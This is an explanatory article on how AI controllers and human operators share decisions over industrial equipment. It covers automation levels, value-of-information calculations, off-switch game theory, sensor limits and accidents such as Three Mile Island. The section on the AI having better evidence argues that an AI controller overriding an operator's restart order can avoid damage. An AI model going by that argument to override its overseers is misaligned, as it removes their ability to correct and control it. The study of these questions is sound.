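# Human operators and AI controllers: who judges whether an action endangers equipment, and who approves it

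## How equipment is controlled and where AI enters

Industrial control means keeping a machine or process in a desired condition by measuring it, comparing the measurement with a target and acting on the difference. In most plants, automatic devices do this from moment to moment. Operators, the people who run the equipment and are allowed to start, change or stop it, supervise these devices and step in when conditions become abnormal. Power stations, chemical plants, laboratories and office ventilation systems work this way.

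AI systems have begun to take over parts of the work, from choosing targets to issuing commands, which raises the question of who judges whether an action would endanger the equipment and who approves it.

### A pump and a tank

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), describes the parts that run a machine such as an electric pump that lifts water from a basin into a tank. A sensor measures a physical property, here the depth of water in the tank. A controller, often a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC), compares the depth with a setpoint, the value the system has to hold. It then sends a command to an actuator, here the drive that sets the speed of the pump's motor. The sensor, controller and actuator together form a control loop.

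Suppose the setpoint is 3.0 metres and the water stands at 2.8. A simple controller adds speed in proportion to the shortfall. If it adds 50 per cent of full speed for each missing metre, a shortfall of 0.2 metres adds 10 per cent. As the water rises and the shortfall shrinks, the controller reduces the extra speed without anyone having to intervene.

One loop can also run inside another. The drive may have its own fast loop that holds the motor at the commanded speed, inside the slower loop that holds the water level. A production schedule may determine that level. According to NIST, the cycle times of such loops range from milliseconds to minutes.

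Alarms and interlocks deal with abnormal conditions. An alarm alerts the operator, say at 3.4 metres, but changes nothing in the machine. An interlock is a fixed rule, in hardware or simple software, that blocks or stops an action when a stated condition holds. For example, it cuts the motor at 3.7 metres and blocks a start when the basin holds too little water for the pump to draw. Plants with serious hazards add a safety layer that does not depend on the normal controller.

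The control room operator sees the level, the motor current and the alarms on a screen, and can change the setpoint, stop the motor, or switch the loop to manual and set the speed directly. The field operator stands next to the pump and can listen to it, look for leaks, close a hand valve or press the local stop button. On a small site, one person does both jobs.

NIST's guide says that human oversight and control are essential in most safety-critical operations. It also notes that people may be unable to act as quickly and consistently as a process demands, so automatic controllers may be necessary. Few people would argue that a person should run the motor's speed loop by hand. The dispute over AI concerns slower decisions that call for some judgement, such as whether to start a pump today.

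### What counts as endangering equipment

Every hour of running wears the pump's bearings and seals, and every start heats the motor's windings. The user accepts this wear to get water. If four starts a day are enough, a controller that starts the pump forty times a day wears it out faster than necessary, even though no single start is dangerous.

A reversible upset is a departure from the intended conditions that leaves no lasting harm once someone or something corrects it. For example, the tank level swings up and down because the controller reacts too strongly. Real plants produce less obvious cases. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) draws on the operating records of an air-handling test plant in South Korea that dries air for a chamber. The plant's incidents include an abnormal oscillation of the drying unit, a repeating cycle in which the unit stopped itself, and a cascade of stops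 at low airflow.

A trip is an automatic stop that protects a machine. It is usually good for the pump, but it can endanger other equipment. If the tank feeds cooling water to a furnace, stopping the pump protects the motor but puts the furnace at risk. Repeated trips and restarts also add wear.

Irreversible damage is harm that only repair or replacement can undo, such as a seized bearing or a burnt-out winding. Running a pump dry can cause such damage quickly, because many shaft seals rely on the pumped water to cool and lubricate them.

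How severe the damage would be is separate from how soon it would happen. A risk is imminent when damage will follow within roughly the time needed to detect the danger, decide and act. A bearing that will probably fail in three months is a serious risk, but operators have time to decide what to do about it. Suppose instead that water will flood the motor if it rises above the rim. It is 30 centimetres below the rim and rising by 2 centimetres a minute, which leaves 15 minutes. An operator who notices the alarm after one minute, thinks for two and stops the motor from the screen has plenty of time. If the remote stop has failed and a colleague needs 12 minutes to walk to the switch, the response takes the whole 15 minutes and the risk is imminent. Whether a danger is imminent therefore depends on which remedies still work, as well as on how soon the water will reach the rim.

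### Three kinds of AI controller

An AI controller is an AI system that chooses actions on physical equipment. Three quite different technologies fit that description.

An optimiser changes setpoints, usually through model predictive control, in which a program uses a numerical model of the plant to predict the result of each possible sequence of settings. For the tank, it might choose a level setpoint for each of the next 24 hours to minimise the pump's total electricity cost while keeping the level between 1.5 and 3.4 metres. The program applies the first setting, takes a new measurement and solves the problem again. The tank would probably fill at night, when electricity is cheap. The calculation includes damage to the pump only if an engineer has added it as a cost or a limit.

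A learned control policy turns readings directly into commands. Designers usually produce it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, mostly in simulation, and adjusts itself towards those that earn a higher score. Once trained, the policy doesn't need to search through possible futures to choose a command. It issues a command for any readings it receives, including those from a failing pump, even if the simulation never included a pump failure.

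Both technologies are older in this field than language models. In their 2026 review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning, *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues judge them more mature and easier to verify. They also note that there are still few demonstrations in real buildings compared with simulation studies.

A language-model agent calls a function, such as "read the tank level" or "set the motor speed", reads the result and then chooses its next step. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) describes a simple demonstrator that linked five language models (three versions of GPT-5 and two open-weight models) to a Siemens PLC holding a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. A person typed an instruction in ordinary language, and the software turned it into an operation that read, wrote or adjusted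 one of those values. Judging whether the motor should run at the requested speed is a separate problem, and evidently a harder one than connecting the model to the PLC.

Designers generally put such agents above the fast loops. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes one such arrangement. "Manager" agents plan and delegate at the level of the production-scheduling software, "operator" agents one level down issue commands to the equipment's functions, and conventional logic below them carries out the repetitive work. Users configure the agents by writing operating procedures into the prompt, without any PLC programming. This makes the agents easier to set up, but the person who shapes an agent's behaviour may know less about the machine than a control engineer would.

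Speed is one reason for the arrangement. Neubauer and colleagues report that agents take seconds to minutes to make each decision. One framework for controlling chillers (the machines that cool a building's water) needs about two seconds a step, which is fast enough for switching chillers on and off over several minutes but too slow for a loop that must respond within a fraction of a second. The technologies can also be combined, and the review favours designs in which a language model explains or tunes an optimiser and the optimiser makes the final numerical choice.

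Joo and Kim went beyond a demonstrator and let their agents change setpoints on the working air-handling plant. Every command passed through a fixed layer of checks, and the agents brought the controlled variable into its target band in 12 of 14 runs. This is useful evidence that an agent can control real equipment, but 14 runs on one plant are few. Reaching the target band also measures only control, so a successful run can still wear the machine badly.

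Ordinary industrial practice seems more cautious. According to an undated article in TechTarget, a trade publication, industrial agents mostly coordinate work around the machinery. They gather data, route jobs and recommend repairs, but rarely control the equipment.

### From advice to unsupervised action

A system's technology does not determine how much authority the system has. For example, a language model may only comment on a pump, while a simple timer may start one with nobody watching.

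The best-known scale of such authority comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. It separates four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The scale has ten levels for choosing an action.

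| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and acts without help |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows them to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
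| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts, and ignores the person |

Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens to the pump when the operator doesn't respond. Level 5 amounts to an approval gate, so the pump stays off if the operator is busy with something else, but at level 6 it starts anyway.

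The scale describes authority better than it predicts how people will use it. An operator who studies each proposal and one who approves them all without review can both be at level 5. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber's critique of such models, agree with him that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

The ten levels also leave out what is at stake. Neubauer and colleagues bring it in with four roles for a language model:

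- The model advises, and a person decides and acts.
- The model produces something, such as code or a set of parameters, and a person reviews it before use.
- The model issues commands without prior approval where little is at stake, as with comfort temperatures.
- The model issues commands without approval where equipment or people could come to harm. The review's examples include equipment sequencing and the emergency shutdown of a boiler.

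The two autonomous roles are harder to separate on a real machine than in theory. Starting the tank's pump is equipment sequencing, which belongs to the high-risk role. But even a seemingly minor adjustment, such as raising the level setpoint by ten centimetres, may cause the control loop to start the pump if it is idle.

To see which roles researchers had tried, Neubauer and colleagues searched Scopus, an index of academic publications, for work from January 2023 to March 2026. They found 142 records and kept 66 peer-reviewed studies. Of these, 32 concern computer models of buildings' energy use and only 15 concern control. None gave a language model the autonomous high-risk role. Four gave it the autonomous low-risk role, at least three of them only in simulation. The other 62 therefore left the decision or the review to a person.

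Evidence from real buildings is thin. Four papers report pilots, and two of them describe the same office, where a language model helped to control heating and cooling over two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks. Reported energy savings were 47.9 per cent in the condition that relied on the language model alone, but the reviewers still class the trial as a system with people in the loop. None of the 66 studies reports sustained routine operation. The reviewers rate none as ready for use now, three as near-term and 63 as research only.

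The review attributes the empty high-risk category to restraint among researchers, which it endorses. It notes that one fine-tuned model named faults almost perfectly but gave unreliable reasons for them. Practical difficulty may also explain part of the gap, since the review says a live trial of control needs an instrumented building, months of time and willing occupants. A single reviewer assigned all the codes, and the corpus leaves out preprints, vendors' demonstrations and any failed deployments that never reached a journal. The finding is therefore good evidence of what peer-reviewed research on buildings had attempted by early 2026, but it gives no failure rate for models in the high-risk role, because no study in the corpus had put a model in that role.

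Both scales classify a system by its authority, and the four roles also classify it by the harm it could do. Neither considers the system's goals, although some bad commands come from bad goals. A controller that counts only the electricity bill may run a pump until it breaks, because its calculation leaves out the cost of the pump. Suppose engineers have fixed this fault and the AI controller is aligned, in the limited sense that it weighs outcomes as the user does, including the cost of damaged equipment. It would give up as much water as the user would to save the same bearing. What could a human operator still add?

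## Why sharing the user's goals does not make the judgement correct

Whether an action is too dangerous depends on how the user values the possible outcomes, what the decision-maker has observed, and how the decision-maker believes the machine behaves. Alignment covers only the user's values, so a controller can share them exactly and still wreck a bearing because it has no evidence of the fault or misreads the evidence it has. A human operator can add a fact about the machine that the controller lacks.

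*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) makes a similar distinction between misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and mistakes, in which the system doesn't know that its outputs will cause harm. In the paper's example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. However, the paper's broad notion of "knowing" includes harm that stems from flawed beliefs inside the system, so a controller might count as misaligned if its training had taught it that grinding bearings are harmless. Under the narrower definition of alignment as weighing outcomes as the user does, that controller is aligned but wrong about bearings.

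### A restart decision

Let G be the gain from an action and L the loss if the action damages the machine. Acting pays on average if

G > L × P(damage | observations, action)

where the last term is the probability of damage, given the action and everything the decision-maker has observed. Dividing both sides by L gives a threshold probability of G/L. The rule treats leaving the machine alone as worth zero, so G has to include whatever a stoppage would cost, such as damage to a furnace that loses its cooling water.

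In an illustrative case, a machine has stopped and could be restarted. A restart gains 2,000 and damage costs 400,000, so the threshold for restarting is a 0.5 per cent chance of damage. Machines of this kind have a bearing fault 0.2 per cent of the time, and restarting with a faulty bearing always ruins the machine. The AI controller's readings of temperature, speed and motor current are the same whether the bearing is sound or faulty, so its estimate of the risk stays at 0.2 per cent and it restarts the machine. On its evidence this is the right decision, with an expected value of 2,000 − 0.002 × 400,000 = 1,200.

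An operator who stood beside the machine as it slowed down heard grinding. Suppose 80 per cent of machines with a faulty bearing make this noise, and 4 per cent of sound ones. In 10,000 such stops the numbers would be roughly these:

| | Grinding | No grinding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty bearing | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound bearing | 399 | 9,581 | 9,980 |
| Total | 415 | 9,585 | 10,000 |

Of the 415 machines that grind, 16 (about 3.9 per cent) have a faulty bearing. That is well above the threshold, so the operator leaves the machine off. The operator and the AI have the same values but reach opposite decisions.

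An inspection would find nothing wrong with 399 of the 415 grinding machines. The operator is still right to stop, because restarting all 415 would gain 830,000 and cost 6.4 million in wrecked machines. Anyone who judged the operator by the share of stops that uncovered a fault would wrongly conclude that stopping was a mistake.

With a microphone, the AI could hear the grinding, but it would also need to know what the noise means. If it assumed that only 8 per cent of faulty bearings grind, it would hear the noise, put the chance of a fault at about 0.4 per cent and restart the machine.

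Engineers could instead make the controller more cautious by raising the cost of damage in its calculation. If they raised it to 2 million, the threshold would fall to 0.1 per cent and the AI would leave this machine off. But it would do so every time, including the 9,980 times in 10,000 when the bearing is sound, and it would no longer weigh outcomes as the user does.

### What it is worth to ask first

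The AI could ask the operator whether the machine was grinding, and restart only if the operator says no. It would then restart in about 95.85 per cent of cases, and in 0.04 per cent of all cases it would ruin a machine whose faulty bearing had made no noise. The expected value is 0.9585 × 2,000 − 0.0004 × 400,000, or about 1,757, compared with 1,200 without asking. Asking avoids 640 of expected damage and gives up 83 of expected production, so it is worthwhile if the delay and the operator's time cost less than about 557 per restart. If each hour of delay costs 300, it is worth waiting a little under two hours for an answer.

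The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can never lower the expected value of a decision. According to *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), the proof requires that the decision-maker maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its probabilities correctly, and that learning leaves its options and values unchanged. At a plant, the condition about options can easily fail, because a remedy available when the AI asked may be gone by the time somebody answers.

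Information can also have no value, because no answer would change the decision. If the restart gained 20,000 instead of 2,000, the threshold would be 5 per cent, and the AI would restart even after hearing about the grinding, so it would have no reason to ask about it.

An AI's confidence is therefore a poor guide to when it should ask. In the original example the AI is 99.8 per cent sure that the bearing is sound, so a rule such as "ask when less than 95 per cent sure" would never lead it to ask a question worth 557. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, replaced such thresholds with a calculation that weighs the expected gain from a question against the user's effort in answering it. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. *Rational Clarification by Assistive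 Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar calculation and adds that an AI can also learn by acting, if the user can correct the action afterwards. That is sensible for a badly worded email but not for a bearing, because nobody can correct the action once the bearing has seized.

These calculations need a list of possible questions and some idea of what the answers would imply. Language models seem to be weak at this. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning staff, in which a simulated operator knew facts that were missing from the agent's records. For instance, one vehicle had to be back at the depot by 10:00. Because each task was an optimisation problem, a solver could work out which facts changed the best plan. The researchers paired many of these facts with "twins" that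 sounded equally important but did not affect the best plan, such as a return time for another vehicle that the plan already met.

Four leading language models planned fairly well when they received every fact at the start, with first plans that were impossible to carry out on 5 to 28 per cent of tasks. When they had to ask for the facts, the figure rose to 58 to 98 per cent. They uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of the twins, which did not matter, so their questions only slightly favoured the relevant facts.

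The tasks did not involve equipment, and one rule made them harder than a conversation at a plant. The operator answered only questions about specific objects, so an agent could not ask whether there was anything else it should know. A real operator might answer that question with "it's grinding". But real people volunteer less information than simulated operators do. In a related trial with 19 participants, people left out the correcting fact in 43 per cent of their replies to a wrong plan, compared with 7 per cent for an ordinary simulated operator.

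### Two machines with the same readings

Shah and colleagues name better capabilities as one of their main remedies for AI mistakes. A better model of bearings would help a controller that detects grinding and misjudges it. But even with a better model, a controller whose readings are the same for a sound bearing and a faulty one would still need to ask the operator.

Any controller chooses an action, or a probability for each possible action, from the readings it has received and its own past commands. If two physical states have produced the same readings and commands, the controller must treat them alike. It can restart both machines, leave both off, or restart each with the same probability. In the example, always restarting is worth 1,200 on average, never restarting is worth nothing, and tossing a fair coin is worth 600. No controller, however intelligent, can average more than 1,200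 on those readings. The operator's hearing raises the figure to 1,757, and a perfect test of the bearing would raise it to 1,996.

The limit applies only while the record stays the same. A controller that had a vibration sensor, or that could turn the shaft slowly and measure the resistance, might tell the two machines apart. The argument therefore supports getting better evidence, and it supports relying on a person only where a person is the best available source of that evidence.

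The same reasoning offers a way to check whether people have additional information. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, give the example of a physician who can tell which of two patients has a collapsed lung although their chest X-rays are identical. That physician must know something that the X-rays don't show. Identical X-rays are rare, so the researchers grouped images that no model of a chosen type could usefully tell apart and tested whether physicians' judgements predicted the diagnosis within each group. The algorithms were more accurate than the physicians on average, but human judgement could improve the predictions for a subset of nearly 30 per cent of patients, which the method could identify in advance.

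This evidence is weaker than the argument about identical readings, because the physicians may have seen something in the image that the models had not learned to use, and a better model could learn to use it. A plant could run a similar test by checking whether operators' objections predicted failures among restarts with similar readings. The test would need many restarts, since there are only 20 faulty bearings in 10,000.

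### The off-switch game

Asking a person for a fact is different from letting that person decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines when a machine that wants to help someone has a reason to let that person overrule it. In the paper's model, a robot considers an action worth U to a human, but does not know U because it is unsure what the human wants. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a perfectly rational human allows the action when U is at least zero and otherwise switches the robot off.

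In this model, waiting is never worse than either alternative. The human allows every good action and blocks every bad one, so the robot gets the average of U with negative values replaced by zero. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

Neth illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. A software assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves 60 per cent of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, Rob is 90 per cent sure that she wants the room. Booking without asking is then worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5.

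A low error rate is enough to cancel such a small advantage. Suppose Rob sometimes hears "yes" as "no" or the reverse, which Neth thinks is one way the result can fail. If the error rate is the same whatever the hotel is worth, asking becomes the worse choice in the 90 per cent case once Rob mishears more than about 1.2 per cent of answers. When Rob is less sure, with the range from −40 to 60, asking remains better until the error rate reaches about 31 per cent.

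Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how steeply the human's chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of waiting, which grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's approval tracks the action's value. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The paper's example of a case where waiting is worse than acting is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about its task and the toddler is a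 poor judge of driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. A robot that is certain of U has no reason to wait for anyone who might judge the action wrongly.

An operator's errors may not follow the pattern in the formula. An operator with no evidence of a bearing fault can approve a restart that wrecks the machine as readily as a harmless one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary patterns of human error, but a designer would still have to find out which pattern fits the operators at a particular plant.

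### Doubt about the user and doubt about the machine

In the off-switch game, the AI is uncertain about the human's preferences. The AI in the restart example knows exactly what the machine and the lost production are worth to the user, but it still has a reason to wait for a human, who may have information it lacks, such as the grinding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in a footnote that a robot that knows the human's utility function exactly but lacks "some key datum that H has" (H is the human) may still choose an action that the human knows to be disastrous.

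The two kinds of doubt look alike in the mathematics because in both cases the robot doesn't know whether U is positive, and a person's answer helps if it carries information about that. In practice they differ in who can settle them. Alice is usually the best authority on whether she wants the hotel, but an operator has no comparable authority on the state of a bearing, and may know more about it than the AI, less, or something different. A supervisor in a distant office who sees the same three readings as the AI and knows no more about the machine can't improve the restart decision by approving it, however conscientious they are.

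Doubt about the user's goals can also stay settled for longer than doubt about the equipment's condition. An AI can gradually learn how much a user minds a broken machine, and the answer may hold for years. But bearings keep wearing, so yesterday's inspection is less reliable evidence of whether a restart is safe today.

### When the AI has the better evidence

In the reverse case, the AI has a vibration sensor that responds to 80 per cent of faulty bearings and 4 per cent of sound ones, while the operator sits in a control room and sees only normal temperature, speed and current. When the sensor responds, the AI puts the chance of a fault at 3.9 per cent and would leave the machine off. The operator, who doesn't know about the sensor, puts it at 0.2 per cent and orders a restart. If the AI has to obey, each of these restarts loses about 13,400 on average. Over 10,000 stops, obeying the operator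 wrecks 20 machines, compared with 4 if the AI follows its own judgement.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) modelled this kind of situation in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, in which the human and the AI each see only part of the world. They proved that if one side's observations add nothing to the other's, the better-informed side can decide alone without any loss. An AI that knows everything relevant that the operator knows therefore never needs to defer to the operator, even a perfectly rational one.

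Often each side knows something that the other doesn't. In the paper's main example, an AI helps to delete files on a computer. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the deletion code is of the old type or the new. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
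| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval without saying which type of code it has, the human does best by approving only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The best arrangement is for the AI to run old code without asking and to wait only with new code, which can crash version 1.0. The human still prevents those crashes, and old code now also runs on version 1.0, where it gains 3. Old code still fails harmlessly on version 2.0, so the average rises to 1.75.

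These theoretical results assume that the human is rational, that waiting does no harm and that there is only one decision to make. The paper also shows that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely decide alone. In the original restart example, then, the operator does not need a veto if they can tell the AI about the grinding and the AI knows what grinding means. In the reversed example, the operator can keep the final say if the AI passes on the vibration reading and the operator understands it. An operator who shares the AI's values would then leave the machine off too.

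It is harder for an AI controller to know which of these situations it is in. It can decide alone if the operator has nothing to add, but it has to judge that from its own model of the machine, which may leave out something that matters. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) found a related problem with preferences. When the human made mistakes, a robot with a correct model of what the human might care about did better than one that followed every order. A robot whose model left out some of those things obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. They recommend that designers err on the side of obedience while such models remain unreliable. A controller whose model doesn't include sound could go wrong in much the same way, by dismissing an operator's objection as a mistake when the operator can hear a bearing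 grinding.

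## What sensors report and what an operator perceives

An AI controller works from numbers, text or images that a chain of devices and programs produces from the machine's physical condition. Each device or program can lose or distort information. A field operator standing next to the machine bypasses most of this chain, but an operator in a control room depends on it almost as much as the AI does.

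### From a worn bearing to a line of text

Suppose the tank's pump has a pit in the outer ring of a bearing. The shaft turns 25 times a second, and the bearing's balls strike the pit 90 times a second. An accelerometer, which turns vibration into an electrical signal, could pick up these knocks, but many small pumps don't have one because every instrument costs money to buy, wire and maintain. Without one, the pit is a hidden state, a physical condition that matters for safety but that no available reading shows directly. It stays hidden until the damage heats the bearing or loads the motor enough to change some other reading.

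Many plants send a sensor's reading to the controller as a current between 4 milliamps, the bottom of the measuring range, and 20 milliamps, the top. For a level sensor that covers 0 to 4 metres, 12 milliamps means 2 metres. An empty tank gives 4 milliamps, so a current of zero indicates a broken wire or a dead sensor. But a sensor stuck at 12 milliamps keeps sending an in-range signal for 2 metres, whatever the actual water level.

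The controller's electronics then sample the signal at intervals. Capturing a vibration takes more than two samples per cycle, so capturing 90 knocks a second takes more than 180 samples a second. At 100 samples a second, the knocks would look like a slower vibration of 10 a second. Engineers prevent such false patterns by filtering out fast signals before sampling, but this also removes the knocks. A database that keeps only one average value a minute doesn't record them either.

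Filters and the metal sheaths that protect thermometers delay readings. If a bearing warms steadily by 5°C a minute and its thermometer has a time constant of two minutes, the reading comes to lag 10°C behind the true temperature. An alarm set at 90°C would then sound when the bearing was at 100°C.

Software then stores the reading under a tag, a short name such as "TI-4107", usually with a unit. A missing or incorrect unit can be as harmful as a bad sensor. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after one program supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds and another treated them as newton-seconds, which are 4.45 times smaller. A reading with the right unit still needs context. According to Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics trade paper, 50°C can be normal in a timber kiln but a sign of a serious fault in a cooling system. AI Sweden's *Semantic data readiness for standardized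 industrial collaboration* states that without shared definitions, data from different systems remain fragmented and hard to interpret.

Finally, a program puts the reading into the text or image that the AI model receives. OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging industrial data, can attach a time and a quality status to each value. If the program passes on only "TI-4107: 71.3", nothing in the input distinguishes a fresh reading from one that froze an hour ago when a cable failed. The model also receives no data between requests. IEEE Computer Society notes that placing an agent close to the process reduces delay, which is important for tasks such as inspecting products by camera but much less so for analysing old records.

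### A drifting sensor in a timber kiln

Drift is a slow change in a sensor's error, and automatic control can conceal it. If the tank's level sensor under-reads by one more centimetre each day, the controller raises the water to compensate, and the screen still shows the setpoint of 3.0 metres. After 40 days the water is at 3.4 metres, where the alarm should sound, but an alarm that uses the same sensor does not. Averaging a hundred readings would reduce random noise by a factor of ten but would not reduce the 40-centimetre error.

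An operator could notice that the water was too close to the rim. Software could compare the reading with a second sensor's, or with the amount of water that had flowed in and out. All of these checks need evidence from outside the control loop.

Researchers at RISE, Sweden's state research institute, tested AI agents that supervised a timber kiln in a simulated sawmill, Elektroniktidningen reports. The agents had to monitor the drying, diagnose faults and request actions within fixed limits. When a humidity sensor gradually began to give wrong values, none of the AI models tested identified the fault. The wrong readings led to damage to the simulated timber, and no alarm went off.

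Timber drying is a demanding test because the most important quantity, moisture, is inside the wood. Linköping University's *Predicting Moisture Content in Timber Drying* describes an attempt to predict how moisture moves through timber as it dries, using industrial X-ray scans made at a research facility in Lund. Sawmills currently use cautious drying schedules, which take extra time and energy. RISE's *Simulate the wood drying process with Torksim or Torksim LC*, which describes a simulation service for sawmills, adds that the timber is valuable. A kiln controller has to infer the wood's condition from the air around it, so an error in the humidity reading also makes its estimate of the wood's condition wrong.

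The result is a warning, but it is hard to say exactly what failed because Elektroniktidningen doesn't name the models or give the number of runs, the size of the drift or the list of tools. The models may have had enough information to find the fault and failed to use it. Or their tools may have given them no second measurement to compare with the first. In that case, as with the two bearings that had identical readings, no model could have distinguished a drifting sensor from a real change in humidity.

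Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, emphasizes the tools. He told the paper that an agent's performance is limited by what its tools let it see, and that how dangerous it is depends on what they let it do. That is plausible, but separating the two explanations would take another experiment in which some agents also received an independent humidity reading.

The report includes no comparison with human operators either, so the trial can't show whether a person would have done better. An experienced kiln operator who saw only the same trend might also have missed the drift, but one who could inspect the timber might have caught it.

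RISE responds by adding descriptions of what each sensor measures, where it is, its unit and which values are plausible in that process. This should prevent an agent from treating a normal kiln temperature as a fault. It would help less with a slow drift, because a drifting value can stay within the plausible range for a long time. The recorded position can also become wrong when someone moves the sensor.

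The trial is part of OTTO, a project studying how to connect industrial control systems to modern IT. *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026), the project description from its funder, Vinnova, lists a budget of 11.82 million kronor and a term from April 2026 to April 2029. The plan includes pilots in real industrial settings, which could provide stronger evidence than a simulated kiln.

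### What a readback confirms

A readback is a value that the equipment reports after a command. Some readbacks merely repeat the command. If an agent writes "start" to a location in the PLC's memory and then reads the same location, it learns only that the PLC stored the word. Other signals give evidence from further along the path to the pump:

| Signal | What it normally confirms | What can still be wrong |
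|---|---|---|
| Start command in the PLC | The controller has ordered a start | The motor has no power |
| Contact on the motor's switch | The switch has closed | A fuse has blown or a cable has broken |
| Motor current | The motor is drawing power | The coupling to the pump has broken |
| Flow in the outlet pipe | Water is moving | The bearing is failing, or the water is going to the wrong tank |

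Each of these signals depends on its own sensor and gives incomplete information. A log that records them all as "pump on" omits the differences between them.

A difference between what sensors reported and what operators perceived contributed to the worst accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open.

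During the accident at Three Mile Island, a lamp in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that a valve had shut. According to *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the accident, the lamp showed only that the electric power used to open the valve had gone off. The valve was still open. Cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and part of the reactor core melted.

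The operators had other evidence. A thermometer on the pipe behind the valve showed about 140°C, and one plant procedure treated anything above about 93°C as a sign that the valve was open. But this valve or another had been leaking slightly and heating the pipe for some time, so the operators were used to high readings. They attributed the rest to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were on the back of the main panel.

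A high water level reading in the pressuriser, a vessel connected to the reactor, also misled the operators. They concluded that the system held too much water, and they cut back the emergency cooling flow. No instrument directly measured how much water covered the core. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that recorded them fell more than two hours behind.

A shift supervisor who had just arrived suspected the relief valve and had a backup valve closed, which stopped the loss. He had the same instruments as his colleagues, but he had not spent two hours assuming the valve was shut.

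An AI controller that read every temperature without tiring might have caught the open valve sooner, but one that had learned what was normal from the plant's own records could also have learned to treat a hot pipe as normal. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required direct evidence of whether such valves were open or closed, either from a position detector or from a reliable indication of flow in the pipe downstream. This gave better evidence to operators and to any automatic system connected to it later.

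### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function acted on a misleading signal, as people had at Three Mile Island. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was ordinary software that followed a fixed rule and contained no AI. It was meant to make the aircraft handle predictably when its nose was too high. If the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing, was too large while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

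The aircraft had two angle sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. In its final report on Lion Air flight 610 (2019), Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that the left sensor, which mechanics had fitted the day before the accident, was miscalibrated by 21 degrees. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to the false readings. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board.

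On 10 March 2019 the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off. According to Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in less than a second, while the right sensor's never exceeded 15.3 degrees. MCAS acted on the left sensor's reading, and the crash killed all 157 people on board. The Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for the false reading, while the US National Transportation Safety Board thought that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor. MCAS had no way of checking the reading, so it would have responded the same way in either case.

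A simple plausibility check might have rejected the Ethiopian reading, because an airliner's angle of attack doesn't jump to 74.5 degrees in a second. The Lion Air error would have been harder to catch this way, since adding 21 degrees to a small angle can give a value possible in flight. Comparing the two sensors on each aircraft would have exposed both faults.

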